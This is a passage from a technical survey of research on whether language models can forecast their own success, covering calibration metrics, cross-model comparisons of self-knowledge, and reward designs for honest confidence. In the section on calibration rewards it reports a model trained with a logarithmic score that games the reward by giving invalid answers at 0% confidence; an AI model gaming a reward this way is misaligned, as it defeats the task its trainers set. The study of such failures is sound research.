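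The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first and then fell below its starting value. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they would complete and slowly on tasks they would fail. For example, suppose a model will solve 60 of 100 tasks and first forecasts 70% for all of them. If it raises its forecast to 90% on those 60, its AUROC goes from 0.5 to 1. If it then gradually raises the other 40 to 90%, its AUROC returns to 0.5, and its average forecast has risen from 70% to 90%.

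By contrast, AUROC increased during the work for every OpenAI model except GPT-5.1 at medium effort. Four configurations gave final estimates that ranked the tasks significantly better than their first forecasts, including GPT-5.1 with no hidden reasoning but not GPT-5.1 at medium effort. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. Several Sonnet models recovered some of their lost AUROC when they reviewed their submitted solutions, so the evidence of failure may have been available earlier without affecting their forecasts.

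### Why thinking helps on some tasks and not others

Yoon and colleagues asked for confidence at the most favourable moment, after the model had considered the question and chosen an answer. On trivia, a reasoning trace can also show which answers come to mind and which facts support them, which is nearly everything the model can find out. If two names seem equally plausible, the model has good reason to state about 50% confidence.

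A reasoning trace can't fully establish whether a software repair is correct. SWE-bench judges a solution with tests the agent doesn't see, and an agent that misreads the problem may write its own tests around the same misunderstanding. When those tests pass, the model has apparent evidence of success even if the repair is wrong. Signs of progress therefore accumulate on failed tasks as well as successful ones, which would fit the slow rise in confidence that Barkan and colleagues found in the Sonnet models. They didn't identify which events raised the forecasts, so this explanation is a guess.

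Question difficulty explains some of the remaining disagreement. R1-Distill-Qwen rarely stated less than 55% confidence, even with a full trace. Its ECE was only 0.042 on TriviaQA, where it was right 73% of the time. But a model that never stated less than 55% confidence would be overconfident by at least 35 percentage points on a test where it was right 20% of the time, however well it ranked its answers. Mei and colleagues likewise found especially poor calibration on SimpleQA, a hard set of factual questions, although they describe reasoning models as well calibrated on knowledge retrieval in general.

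On Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder still, the early reasoning model o1 had only a slightly lower calibration error than GPT-4o. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found much lower errors for these later reasoning models than for their predecessors. Overconfidence on hard questions therefore varies among reasoning models, and differences between generations can be larger than the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models.

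The favourable results are limited evidence that reasoning training improves forecasts made before an attempt. A reasoning model can solve a short question in its trace before it gives a forecast, so the forecast may reflect its confidence in an answer it already has. It can't do this on longer tasks. In the only test that used longer tasks and included both kinds of model, the reasoning models' first forecasts were no better than the non-reasoning models' at identifying the tasks they would fail.

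## Whether a model's forecast is about itself or about task difficulty in general

A model can forecast its own success fairly well just by recognising which tasks are hard for language models in general. To test whether a forecast also reflects something specific to the model, researchers compare it with other models' results as well as the model's own. If it predicts both equally well, it reflects general difficulty, while any extra accuracy on the model's own results is specific to that model.

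Suppose models A and B attempt four tasks. Both pass task 1 and fail task 4, but only A passes task 2 and only B passes task 3. The table shows two sets of forecasts that model A might make.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | AUROC on A's results | AUROC on B's results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's result | pass | pass | fail | fail | – | – |
| B's result | pass | fail | pass | fail | – | – |
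| Forecasts from general difficulty | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Forecasts with a self-specific signal | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.75 |

The general forecasts are good enough to rule out giving model A the fourth task, but not to choose between A and B for the second or third. The difference also matters for the effect of scale, since a larger model may make better forecasts only because it knows more about which tasks are hard.

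### A shared sense of difficulty

*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) tested 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on six benchmarks: SQuAD (factual questions, here without their source passages), MMLU-Pro, LegalBench (questions about contracts), MathBench (the paper's name for a set of competition problems), the harder Omni-MATH, and SciCode (scientific programming). Before attempting a task, each model wrote a brief reason and then answered yes or no to whether it could solve it. Moran and Whiting avoided numerical forecasts because models from different companies use the numbers differently.

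They first used factor analysis to look for a few hidden scales that could explain a pattern in many answers. If all the models ranked the questions by difficulty in the same way, a single scale would explain most of the variation, and the models would differ only in where on that scale they switched from yes to no.

Ordinary correlation can miss this kind of agreement. Suppose two models rank ten questions in the same order of difficulty, but one answers yes to the easiest eight and the other to the easiest three. The correlation between their answers is 0.33. Moran and Whiting therefore used tetrachoric correlation, which treats each yes or no as a hidden level of confidence above or below the model's own cut-off. In this example, the tetrachoric correlation would be 1.

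One scale explained 55% of the variation in forecasts on SQuAD and 48% on MMLU-Pro. Moran and Whiting group LegalBench with these two benchmarks, but its results look more like two scales than one, because the first scale explained 36% of the variation and a second explained 31%. Moran and Whiting treat the results on mathematics and programming as exploratory because those forecasts didn't fit the method's assumptions.

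The models' results also followed a shared scale, which explained 68% of the variation on SQuAD. Across all SQuAD questions, this scale correlated at 0.59 with the shared scale of forecasts. The correlation fell to 0.23 without the questions on which nearly all the models gave the same forecast or had the same result. On MathBench, it fell from 0.21 to zero. Removing the easiest and hardest questions would lower almost any such correlation, but values this low mean that the models' shared sense of difficulty was a poor predictor of their results on the remaining questions.

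### Whether the more confident model does better

A single scale left almost half the variation in SQuAD forecasts unexplained. To test whether the unexplained part contained a signal specific to each model, Moran and Whiting compared the models two at a time. They scored the forecasts for each question +1 if only model A predicted success, −1 if only model B did, and 0 if they agreed, and they scored the results the same way. They then used Kendall's tau to measure how consistently, across all pairs of questions, the one with the higher forecast score also had the higher result score. Tau is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for no relation and −1 for perfect disagreement.

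Covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together, follows similar logic and is easier to take apart. If $c$ stands for a model's forecasts and $r$ for its results, then

$$\text{cov}(c_A - c_B,\ r_A - r_B) = \bigl[\text{cov}(c_A, r_A) - \text{cov}(c_A, r_B)\bigr] + \bigl[\text{cov}(c_B, r_B) - \text{cov}(c_B, r_A)\bigr].$$

Each bracket measures how much better a model's forecasts fit its own results than the other model's results. If the forecasts reflect only general difficulty, and the two models tend to fail the same tasks, both brackets are close to zero.

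The average tau was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on Omni-MATH and 0.072 on MathBench. Moran and Whiting compared these values with those from shuffled data, in which they reordered the questions separately for each model but kept each forecast with its result. This preserves how well each model predicts its own results but removes any overlap between the models. On every benchmark except MathBench, tau was significantly higher in the shuffled data than in the real data, so most of the useful information in the forecasts applied to both models.

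Even a small positive tau can arise without a self-specific signal. Suppose model A is compared with a model B that fails every question and always predicts failure. The differences between them then depend only on A's forecasts and results, so tau will be positive if A can tell easy questions from hard ones. When Moran and Whiting kept only pairs of models with similar accuracy, the average tau fell to about zero on every benchmark except MathBench. Closer matching left fewer pairs, so these averages are less precise.

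### A model's own forecast against the consensus

Moran and Whiting also asked selected models the same question 20 times and used the share of yes answers as the forecast. They compared this with the consensus, which is the average of all the models' single yes-or-no forecasts. The last column of the table gives results for a simple classifier that uses features of the question and of the model's written reasons, such as their length and the number of hedging words. All figures are AUROCs for predicting the named model's results.

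| Benchmark | Model | Own forecast | Consensus | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.683 |
| SQuAD | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.657 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.706 |
| LegalBench | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.788 |
| MathBench | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.703 |
| Omni-MATH | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.619 |
| SciCode | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.539 |

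The consensus did better in six of the seven cases and almost equally well in the other. But averaging many forecasts cancels out random errors, and some of the forecasts came from stronger models. A model's own forecast could therefore do worse than the consensus and still contain some information specific to that model.

The text classifier beat the model's own forecast in four cases. Moran and Whiting conclude that the written reasons contained information that the models' final answers didn't use. But the classifier had also learned from the model's graded results on other questions, and the model never saw those results.

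### The exception in mathematics

On MathBench, tau did not fall when Moran and Whiting matched models by accuracy. They found that the signal came from pairs of one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model, which had a median tau of 0.129. Pairs of two models of the same type had no statistically significant signal.

The signal may come from inline solving, in which a model solves the problem even though the prompt asks only for a forecast. The models' written reasons show that the reasoning model did this on many of the problems that produced the signal, so its supposed forecasts on those problems were after-answer confidence.

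To measure how common inline solving was, Moran and Whiting wrote a detector that flags a response if it has at least three of five features: phrases such as "therefore", mathematical notation, words such as "simplify", numbered steps, and a length of more than 120 words. They had no labelled examples to test the detector on, but they checked a sample by hand. The detector found much more inline solving in reasoning models.

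Inline solving probably explains much of the signal in the mixed pairs, but it doesn't as easily explain the lack of signal between two reasoning models. Moran and Whiting say this lack is expected if both models are calculating rather than introspecting. But if both models solve the problem first, each forecast should reflect that model's own attempt, which would produce a positive tau. Perhaps reasoning models solve most of these problems and expect to, so there are few disagreements to measure. A direct test would be to prevent the models from working on the problem before they forecast and check whether the signal in mixed pairs disappears.

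Moran and Whiting don't count inline solving as self-assessment, because they define self-assessment as judging one's capabilities without using them. The resulting forecast can still be useful to a user, and long thinking before stating confidence often improves calibration. But inline solving requires an attempt at the problem. If someone asks five models for forecasts to choose one, and all five solve the problem first, that person has paid for five solutions and could compare the answers instead.

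On long tasks, a model can't solve the problem while making its forecast, so it would have to judge its chances from what it knows about its abilities. The MathBench results provide no evidence that it can do this.

### Finer measures and a small signal

A yes-or-no answer can hide a self-specific signal. In the four-task example, if model A answers yes whenever its estimate is above 50%, both sets of forecasts become yes, yes, yes, no. Over many questions, the two estimates will sometimes fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, so the signal should weaken but not disappear. Moran and Whiting also took most forecasts only once, with random sampling turned off, so a marginal yes counted the same as a firm one. Their method therefore can't support the claim of "no signs" in their title. Some studies with finer measures have found a small signal.

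In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues compared P(IK), the forecast they trained models to make from the question alone, across two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different pretraining text. Model A was trained on four passes through a high-quality dataset, and model B on one pass mixed with a larger amount of web text. On TriviaQA, there were 650 questions that only A answered correctly and 826 that only B did. Model A's forecasts averaged 46.3% on the questions only it got right and 40.8% on those only B got right. Model B's forecasts averaged 47.7% on the questions only it got right and 40.9% on those only A got right.

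Each model had trained on its own results, so it could have learned these differences from the training examples. A second experiment removed this advantage by training forecasters from both models on the same results. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B. They trained each model to predict its own success or the other model's from MMLU questions alone. The table gives the AUROCs.

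| Study | Results to predict | Forecaster built from the same model | Forecaster built from the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues | Model A | 0.863 | 0.863 |
| Kadavath and colleagues | Model B | 0.872 | 0.846 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Qwen2.5 72B | 0.763 | 0.732 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | 0.747 | 0.753 |

Qwen predicted Llama's results slightly better than Llama did, and Xiao and colleagues conclude from this that models have little or no special knowledge of their own success. But Qwen may be better at forecasting any model's results. Averaging the self-advantage (how much better a model predicts its own results than the other model does) over both targets cancels out this difference in general skill, and leaves about 0.01 in each study. The same calculation for two pairs of 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in Xiao and colleagues' results gives 0.009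 and 0.005. With about 3,500 test questions, differences this small could be chance, though all of them are positive.

Any such signal matters much less than knowing the answer. When Xiao and colleagues also showed the forecasters Llama's answers, Qwen judged them with an AUROC of 0.875, against 0.788 for Llama itself. Qwen was stronger on MMLU, so it could recognise wrong answers more often.

### Where models disagree

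Signals specific to a model's own ability may be hard to find because models usually succeed and fail on the same questions. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) found that pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. Evidence in Llama's activations that Llama will succeed is therefore also good evidence that Qwen will.

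Ashuach and colleagues trained probes to predict a model's success before it answered. One probe used the model's own activations, and others used the activations of different models reading the same question. On complete test sets, the model's own probe had no consistent advantage. When they scored the same probes only on questions where the two models had different results, the model's own probe did better on factual questions in all nine combinations of model and dataset, closing about 5% of the gap between the best probe of another model and a perfect AUROC, but it had no advantage in mathematics.

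The advantage on factual questions began around the tenth to fifteenth layer and grew in later layers. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that it reflects which facts each model can recall, whereas the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends mostly on its structure. This explanation would also fit the crossed P(IK) test, in which the two models were trained on different text and answered trivia questions.

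Ashuach and colleagues call this signal "privileged knowledge", which may suggest that it is stronger than it is. Their figures imply that on TriviaQA questions where models disagreed, even a model's own probe averaged an AUROC of only about 0.5 to 0.6. Selecting questions where models disagreed also exaggerates the gap between how well forecasts predict a model's own results and another model's. In the four-task example, A's self-specific forecasts would have an AUROC of 1 for A's results and 0 for B's if only the second and third tasks were counted.

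Model size had no clear effect on self-advantage. Ashuach and colleagues added a 32-billion-parameter model, and its self-advantage on TriviaQA disagreements was 0.022, within the range of 0.015 to 0.034 for the three smaller models.

### Predicting an answer and predicting success

The strongest evidence that models can have information about themselves comes from a different kind of prediction. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own responses, such as the second character or whether a number would be even, without writing out any reasoning. It then trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour and compared how well each predicted that behaviour.

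Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, although GPT-4o was generally more capable. When the researchers changed a trained model's behaviour with further fine-tuning, its predictions changed to match, even though the fine-tuning included no examples of self-prediction. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may work out its response internally and then identify the property it was asked about.

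A model that can predict it will answer "B" can't necessarily predict whether B is correct. The training in *Looking Inward* also didn't help on tasks that required reasoning over long outputs, such as writing a story, or on related tests of self-awareness. *Looking Inward* therefore shows that a model's forecasts can reflect something specific to that model when responses are short, but offers little evidence about forecasts of success on long tasks.

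### Whether larger models know themselves better

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) examined how well models predict their own tendencies, such as how often they abandon a correct answer when a user objects. They tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and six smaller models. Eight of their nine evaluations concern behaviour rather than success at tasks.

When models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions of their own behaviour had an average correlation of 0.04 with what they did. Showing them the exact test items raised this to 0.24. Specifying which model the question was about did not help, since asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, and the average of other models' predictions about themselves gave 0.35.

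Blandfort and Pawar tested the effect of scale on only four evaluations, all based on short text answers, because some frontier models' behaviour hardly varied on the agentic tests. When shown the test items, frontier models made predictions that correlated at 0.36 with their own behaviour, compared with 0.32 for smaller models. The frontier models did as well when asked about AI agents in general, and their predictions fit the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that frontier models understand AI assistants in general better than smaller models do, but don't know more about themselves. The gain was too small to be statistically reliable, and the data do not rule out a modest improvement in self-knowledge.

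In the ninth evaluation, which is closer to a forecast of success, models saw 20 questions from each MMLU subject and predicted their own accuracy. Across subjects, their predictions had a correlation of 0.43 with their actual accuracy, compared with 0.40 when they predicted the accuracy of AI agents in general. But models mostly found the same subjects hard. Only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to one model, so self-knowledge could add almost nothing to the predictions.

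A further test suggests that a self-specific signal need not come from self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict the MMLU accuracy of another named model. On their development data, the predictions correlated more strongly with the predicting model's own accuracy (0.28) than with the named model's (0.21). A model may use its own knowledge to judge how hard a question is, so its predictions may reflect its own accuracy whichever model it is asked about.

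*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) found a clearer advantage for larger models. It had 15 models rank four MMLU questions at a time by how hard each question would be for the model itself. The larger models put about 70% of question pairs in the right order and the smaller ones about 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Reasoning models scored 68.3% and their non-reasoning counterparts 68.7%, although the reasoning models answered more of the questions correctly (88.2% against 80.1%). Larger models showed no such advantage on the benchmark's other tests, which covered predicting refusals and word associations.

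This is weak evidence about forecasts of success because the ranking also depends on the length of the answers. Questions answered incorrectly count as harder than those answered correctly, but when two answers are both right or both wrong, the question with the longer response counts as harder. At 88.2% accuracy, two random questions have different outcomes only about 21% of the time, so response length decides the order of the other 79% of pairs. The smaller models also score lower partly because rankings in the wrong format count as errors. Ezra and colleagues didn't compare the rankings with other models' results, so the larger models may just have a better sense of which questions are hard or need long answers in general.

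## Training models to forecast their own success

A model can forecast its own success poorly because it has no information about which tasks it will fail, or because it has that information but no incentive to report it. Standard RLVR never rewards an accurate probability, so researchers can test the second explanation by adding such a reward. If the forecasts then improve while task accuracy stays the same, the model probably had much of the information already. But it could also have learned from thousands of graded attempts, for example which subjects it usually gets wrong, so results on subjects outside the training data are better evidence.

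Most of these experiments train the model's confidence in an answer it has already given. Three also train a forecast that the model makes before starting work or after choosing only its first action.

### A reward for honest probabilities

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes an answer and then its confidence $q$. With $c$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

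$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being correct. If the model states 60%, it earns 0.84 when it is right and $-0.36$ when it is wrong, an average of 0.36. If it claims certainty, it earns 1 when right and $-1$ when wrong, an average of only 0.20. For an answer with a success probability of $p$, the average reward is

$$p^2 - (q - p)^2.$$

The second term vanishes only when $q = p$, so for any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the model reports its true probability of being correct. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. The reward therefore favours both accuracy and calibration.

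The reward must include a point for a correct answer, because otherwise a model can earn a perfect score by deliberately answering wrong and stating 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues rewarded only calibration and applied the reward to the whole response, accuracy fell to zero.

The same problem can return if the logarithmic score replaces the squared error. The reward is then $c + c\ln q + (1-c)\ln(1-q)$. An honest model with a 60% chance of success gets $0.6 - 0.673 = -0.07$ on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets 0. A deliberately wrong answer gets a higher average reward whenever the best available answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct. A larger bonus for correct answers lowers this threshold but can't remove it, because when the chance of success $p$ is small, the average logarithmic penalty is roughly $p\ln(1/p)$, which exceeds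 any fixed multiple of $p$ once $p$ is small enough. With the squared error, a bonus of one point is always enough because the error can never exceed 1.

Damani and colleagues confirmed this with a guessing game in which a model was given up to five random draws and had to predict the next. The model trained with the logarithmic score almost always gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence and had zero accuracy. The prompt included the invalid answer as an option, which made the loophole easy to find. The model trained with the squared error was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, the logarithmic version didn't fall into giving invalid answers and was only slightly worse than the squared-error version, with 59.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.07.

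### Results on trained and new tasks

The main experiments compare RLCR with ordinary RLVR, both starting from Qwen2.5-7B. All the figures measure after-answer confidence.

| Training questions | Test | Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA | Six other tests | RLVR | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
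| HotpotQA | Six other tests | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Three maths tests | RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Mathematics | Three maths tests | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics | Five other tests | RLVR | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Five other tests | RLCR | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

On the trained tasks, RLCR was slightly less accurate than RLVR, so better performance can't explain its gains. The information needed to estimate confidence also seems to have been available without the new reward. On HotpotQA, RLCR brought the AUROC of stated confidence close to the 0.72 that the RLVR model's token probabilities had already reached. In mathematics, a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier trained to predict whether the RLVR model's solutions were correct reached 0.78, so the solutions contained evidence of whether they were correct that the model's stated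 confidence didn't reflect.

Instructions to analyse uncertainty can't replace a training reward for calibration. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.09 even when Damani and colleagues told it not to analyse its uncertainty, while the RLVR model had an ECE of 0.34 with that analysis.

After training on HotpotQA, the model could rank answers by how likely they were to be correct almost as well on other subjects (AUROC 0.68, compared with 0.69 on HotpotQA), but its confidence was much less well calibrated, with ECE rising from 0.03 to 0.21. On the new subjects, it also tended to give incompatible answers to the same question probabilities that added up to more than 100%.

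Other models gained less. With Qwen3-8B, RLCR lowered ECE on HotpotQA from RLVR's 0.36 to 0.23, but raised AUROC only from 0.53 to 0.58. In another run, Damani and colleagues started from the Qwen2.5-7B model already trained with RLVR and applied the calibration reward only to its analysis and confidence. ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC reached only 0.53. A calibration reward can therefore correct a model's average confidence without making it much better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

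### A forecast before thinking

In June 2026, Finlay and colleagues introduced CALIBER, which trains a model to state its probability of success before it starts thinking and its confidence in its answer afterward. If the model solves a problem in 24 of 32 attempts, the target for the forecast is 0.75 in every attempt, while the target for the confidence is 1 in the 24 correct attempts and 0 in the other eight. CALIBER scores both probabilities by squared error and also gives the model a point for a correct answer.

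The headline results concern after-answer confidence on 1,000 mathematics problems.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | RLVR | 78.9% | 0.211 | 0.502 |
| 7B | RLCR | 78.6% | 0.092 | 0.753 |
| 7B | CALIBER | 78.0% | 0.028 | 0.806 |
| 30B | RLVR | 83.3% | 0.162 | 0.528 |
| 30B | RLCR | 82.6% | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| 30B | CALIBER | 81.7% | 0.022 | 0.797 |

CALIBER clearly helped the smaller model, but at 30 billion parameters it did about as well as RLCR. Finlay and colleagues report the in-advance forecasts only as averages, one for questions the model went on to answer correctly and one for those it got wrong. Combining these averages with the model's accuracy gives the overconfidence in the next table, where a negative number means underconfidence.

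| Test | 7B forecast when right | 7B forecast when wrong | 7B overconfidence (points) | 30B forecast when right | 30B forecast when wrong | 30B overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 78.5% | 62.6% | −3 | 93.6% | 91.2% | 11 |
| GPQA | 52.8% | 51.0% | 13 | 89.0% | 88.8% | 31 |
| TriviaQA | 64.1% | 51.4% | −4 | 89.9% | 88.5% | 32 |
| SimpleQA | 42.9% | 37.2% | 32 | 87.8% | 87.6% | 83 |

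The smaller model learned to forecast its success to some extent, and this carried over to trivia. The larger model forecast about a 90% chance of success on almost every question, including those in SimpleQA, where it was right 5% of the time. This failure doesn't show in its expected calibration error (ECE) after answering, which was low.

Finlay and colleagues also trained models to give only the early forecast, in a simplified version of a method called CoCA. On the mathematics problems, these forecasts had an AUROC of 0.681 at 7 billion parameters and 0.508 at 30 billion. The larger model still had a low ECE of 0.023, because it gave nearly the same forecast every time and that forecast matched its accuracy.

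The larger model's failure may come from the training method, so these results don't show that larger models are worse at forecasting. The two models have different architectures, and the 30-billion-parameter model spent 100 steps learning to forecast before the other rewards were added, compared with 400 for the smaller one. This warm-up matters because all the attempts at a problem share one forecast target. If the forecasts are nearly identical, their rewards are too, and the rewards for correct answers dominate the GRPO update. When Finlay and colleagues used all the rewards from the start, the forecasts collapsed to a handful of values and never recovered.

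Swapping the two targets made little difference to the 7-billion-parameter model on the mathematics problems, but it raised ECE at both model sizes on the three other tests. A single outcome is a valid target for an early forecast in principle, since outcomes average to the success rate, but it is much noisier. Using the success rate as the target for after-answer confidence does more harm, because it doesn't train the model to distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same problem.

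### Whether calibration costs accuracy

Researchers disagree about how much a calibration reward reduces accuracy. Ma and colleagues argue that the goals of accuracy and calibration conflict. Their proof has a gap, but the goals could still conflict in practice. Their method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimisation), applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer tokens and the calibration reward only to the confidence tokens. The confidence target is a mixture of the answer's own correctness and the success rate over the group of attempts.

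*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) ran RLCR as a baseline on three models. The table shows accuracy after training with and without the RLCR reward.

| Study | Model and test | RLVR | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Finlay and colleagues | 7B, mathematics | 78.9% | 78.6% |
| Finlay and colleagues | 30B, mathematics | 83.3% | 82.6% |
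| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56.9% | 54.8% |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 66.6% | 66.0% |
| Lee and Lee | Llama 8B distilled from R1, mathematics | 59.5% | 52.1% |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 60.4% | 56.5% |

The loss in accuracy ranges from almost nothing to 7 points. Part of the loss in Ma and colleagues' experiment comes from the prompt, since the RLVR model's accuracy also fell, to 57.4%, when it had to state its confidence. The RLCR model averaged less than one point below that. It was 2 to 3 points more accurate on the three easier tests, but 4 points less accurate on AIME25 and 7 points less accurate on AIME24, the two hardest. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so these losses amount to one or two problems.

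Accuracy would plausibly fall more on hard problems because RLCR can reinforce wrong reasoning when every attempt at a problem fails. Ordinary GRPO makes no update in that case, but RLCR gives the highest reward to the attempts that stated the lowest confidence, and the update reinforces all their tokens. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse because it enlarges even small differences in reward. Damani and colleagues and Finlay and colleagues both left out that division and found some of the smallest losses in accuracy. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

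DCPO avoids the problem by keeping the calibration reward away from the reasoning. It averaged 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128, and without the separation accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. Its error measure may not help, though, because it penalises the absolute difference between confidence and target, which rewards stating the median target instead of the mean. Suppose a model solves a problem in 60% of attempts and can't tell which ones are right. With equal weights in the mixture, the target is 0.8 for correct answers and 0.3 for wrong ones. The model then maximises its expected reward by always stating 80%, whereas with squared error it would do so by stating 60%.

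### Models that rarely try a low number

Training with a calibration reward doesn't easily stop a model from stating only a few high confidence values. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that RLCR training lowered Qwen3-8B's expected calibration error (ECE) but didn't raise its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder of two mathematics tests, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

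The paper's remedy, CalibSFT, adds supervised training before reinforcement learning. The starting model attempts each question 50 times, and each response gets a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own correctness (1 or 0). For a question with a 60% success rate, the target is again 0.8 for correct responses and 0.3 for incorrect ones, which averages to 0.6 across all the responses. Since 61% of the raw targets are 0 or 1, CalibSFT selects equal numbers of responses for each target value. The model learns confidence from every response but reasoning only from correct ones, so it learns to state low confidence without learning to reproduce mistakes. Across 16 benchmarks, starting from CalibSFT improved calibration and discrimination for five reinforcement learning methods, with similar accuracy.

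Lee and Lee address a different problem, in which a model is confident in its answer despite flawed reasoning. In their method, RL-ARC, the model states its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. A penalty grows with the gap between the two probabilities when the answer is correct, and with confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. Compared with RLCR, RL-ARC raised Qwen3-8B's AUROC on mathematics from 0.76 to 0.83 and lowered its ECE on other subjects from 0.22 to 0.17.

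Some of RL-ARC's lower ECE may come from a general shift towards low numbers. With both penalty weights set to 1, the best confidence to state for an answer with success probability $p$ is

$$q = \frac{p}{1 + p(1-p)},$$

so a 60% chance calls for a stated 48%. Any positive weights push confidence below the true probability. This helps on new subjects if a model is overconfident there, but it isn't better self-knowledge. The higher AUROC is stronger evidence, although Qwen2.5-7B showed no such gain on new subjects, where both methods scored 0.54.

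### Asking small models whether they know

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) trained models on a simpler forecast. The model answers a trivia question in one prompt, and in a separate prompt it outputs yes or no when asked whether it knows the answer. It earns one point for a correct answer and one for a yes or no that matches the result. If its chance of answering correctly is $p$, its average total is $2p$ points with a yes and 1 point with a no, so yes scores higher when $p$ exceeds one half.

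The method, ESMA, makes many copies of the model with small random changes to the weights. It scores each copy on both prompts, then moves the original weights towards the changes that scored well. Park and colleagues measured the results with type 2 $d'$, where zero means the yes-or-no answers carry no information about success.

| Model | Accuracy | Type 2 $d'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 42.9% → 41.9% | 0.20 → 0.93 |
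| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.7% → 51.2% | 0.29 → 1.02 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.4% → 60.7% | 0.64 → 0.94 |

The larger models forecast better before training, but afterwards all three had an AUROC of about 0.75 when Park and colleagues used the probability of "yes" as the forecast. The smallest model's forecasts improved greatly while its accuracy fell slightly, which is the clearest evidence that the models had lacked an incentive to forecast well. Fleming and Lau reject type 2 $d'$ as a measure, but the AUROC supports the same conclusion.

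Size may still affect trained forecasts, since the three models cover a narrow range of sizes. The 52-billion-parameter model that Kadavath and colleagues trained to forecast had an AUROC of 0.864 on the same trivia dataset, so scores above 0.75 are clearly possible. The methods differ, however, so size may not be the reason for the higher score.

Park and colleagues also tested whether the forecasts reflect what the model knows or only how familiar the topic is. They taught the 1.5-billion-parameter model half of a set of questions about invented events, then applied ESMA using only ordinary trivia. Type 2 $d'$ on the invented questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65, so the forecasts reflected facts the model had only just learned. But the model answered about 51% of these questions correctly, which suggests that it mostly got the taught half right. It could therefore have forecast well just by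 recognising questions it had seen in training.

### Agents that predict the outcome of a task

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) extended these rewards to tasks with many steps. At each step in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, the agent chose an action and stated its chance of completing the task. The training scored each estimate against the final outcome.

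The first step comes closest to a forecast made in advance, because the agent has chosen an action but hasn't seen the result. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent, AUROC at this step rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700 under four versions of the reward. The task success rate stayed at about 20%, so better performance doesn't explain the gain. The agent learned to predict which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail, which can't be predicted before an attempt begins.

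When run on 64 tasks without random sampling, the untrained agent always stated exactly 50% confidence at the first step. But its average confidence over the first three steps predicted which tasks it would complete with an AUROC of 0.825. Training mainly made this information available earlier.

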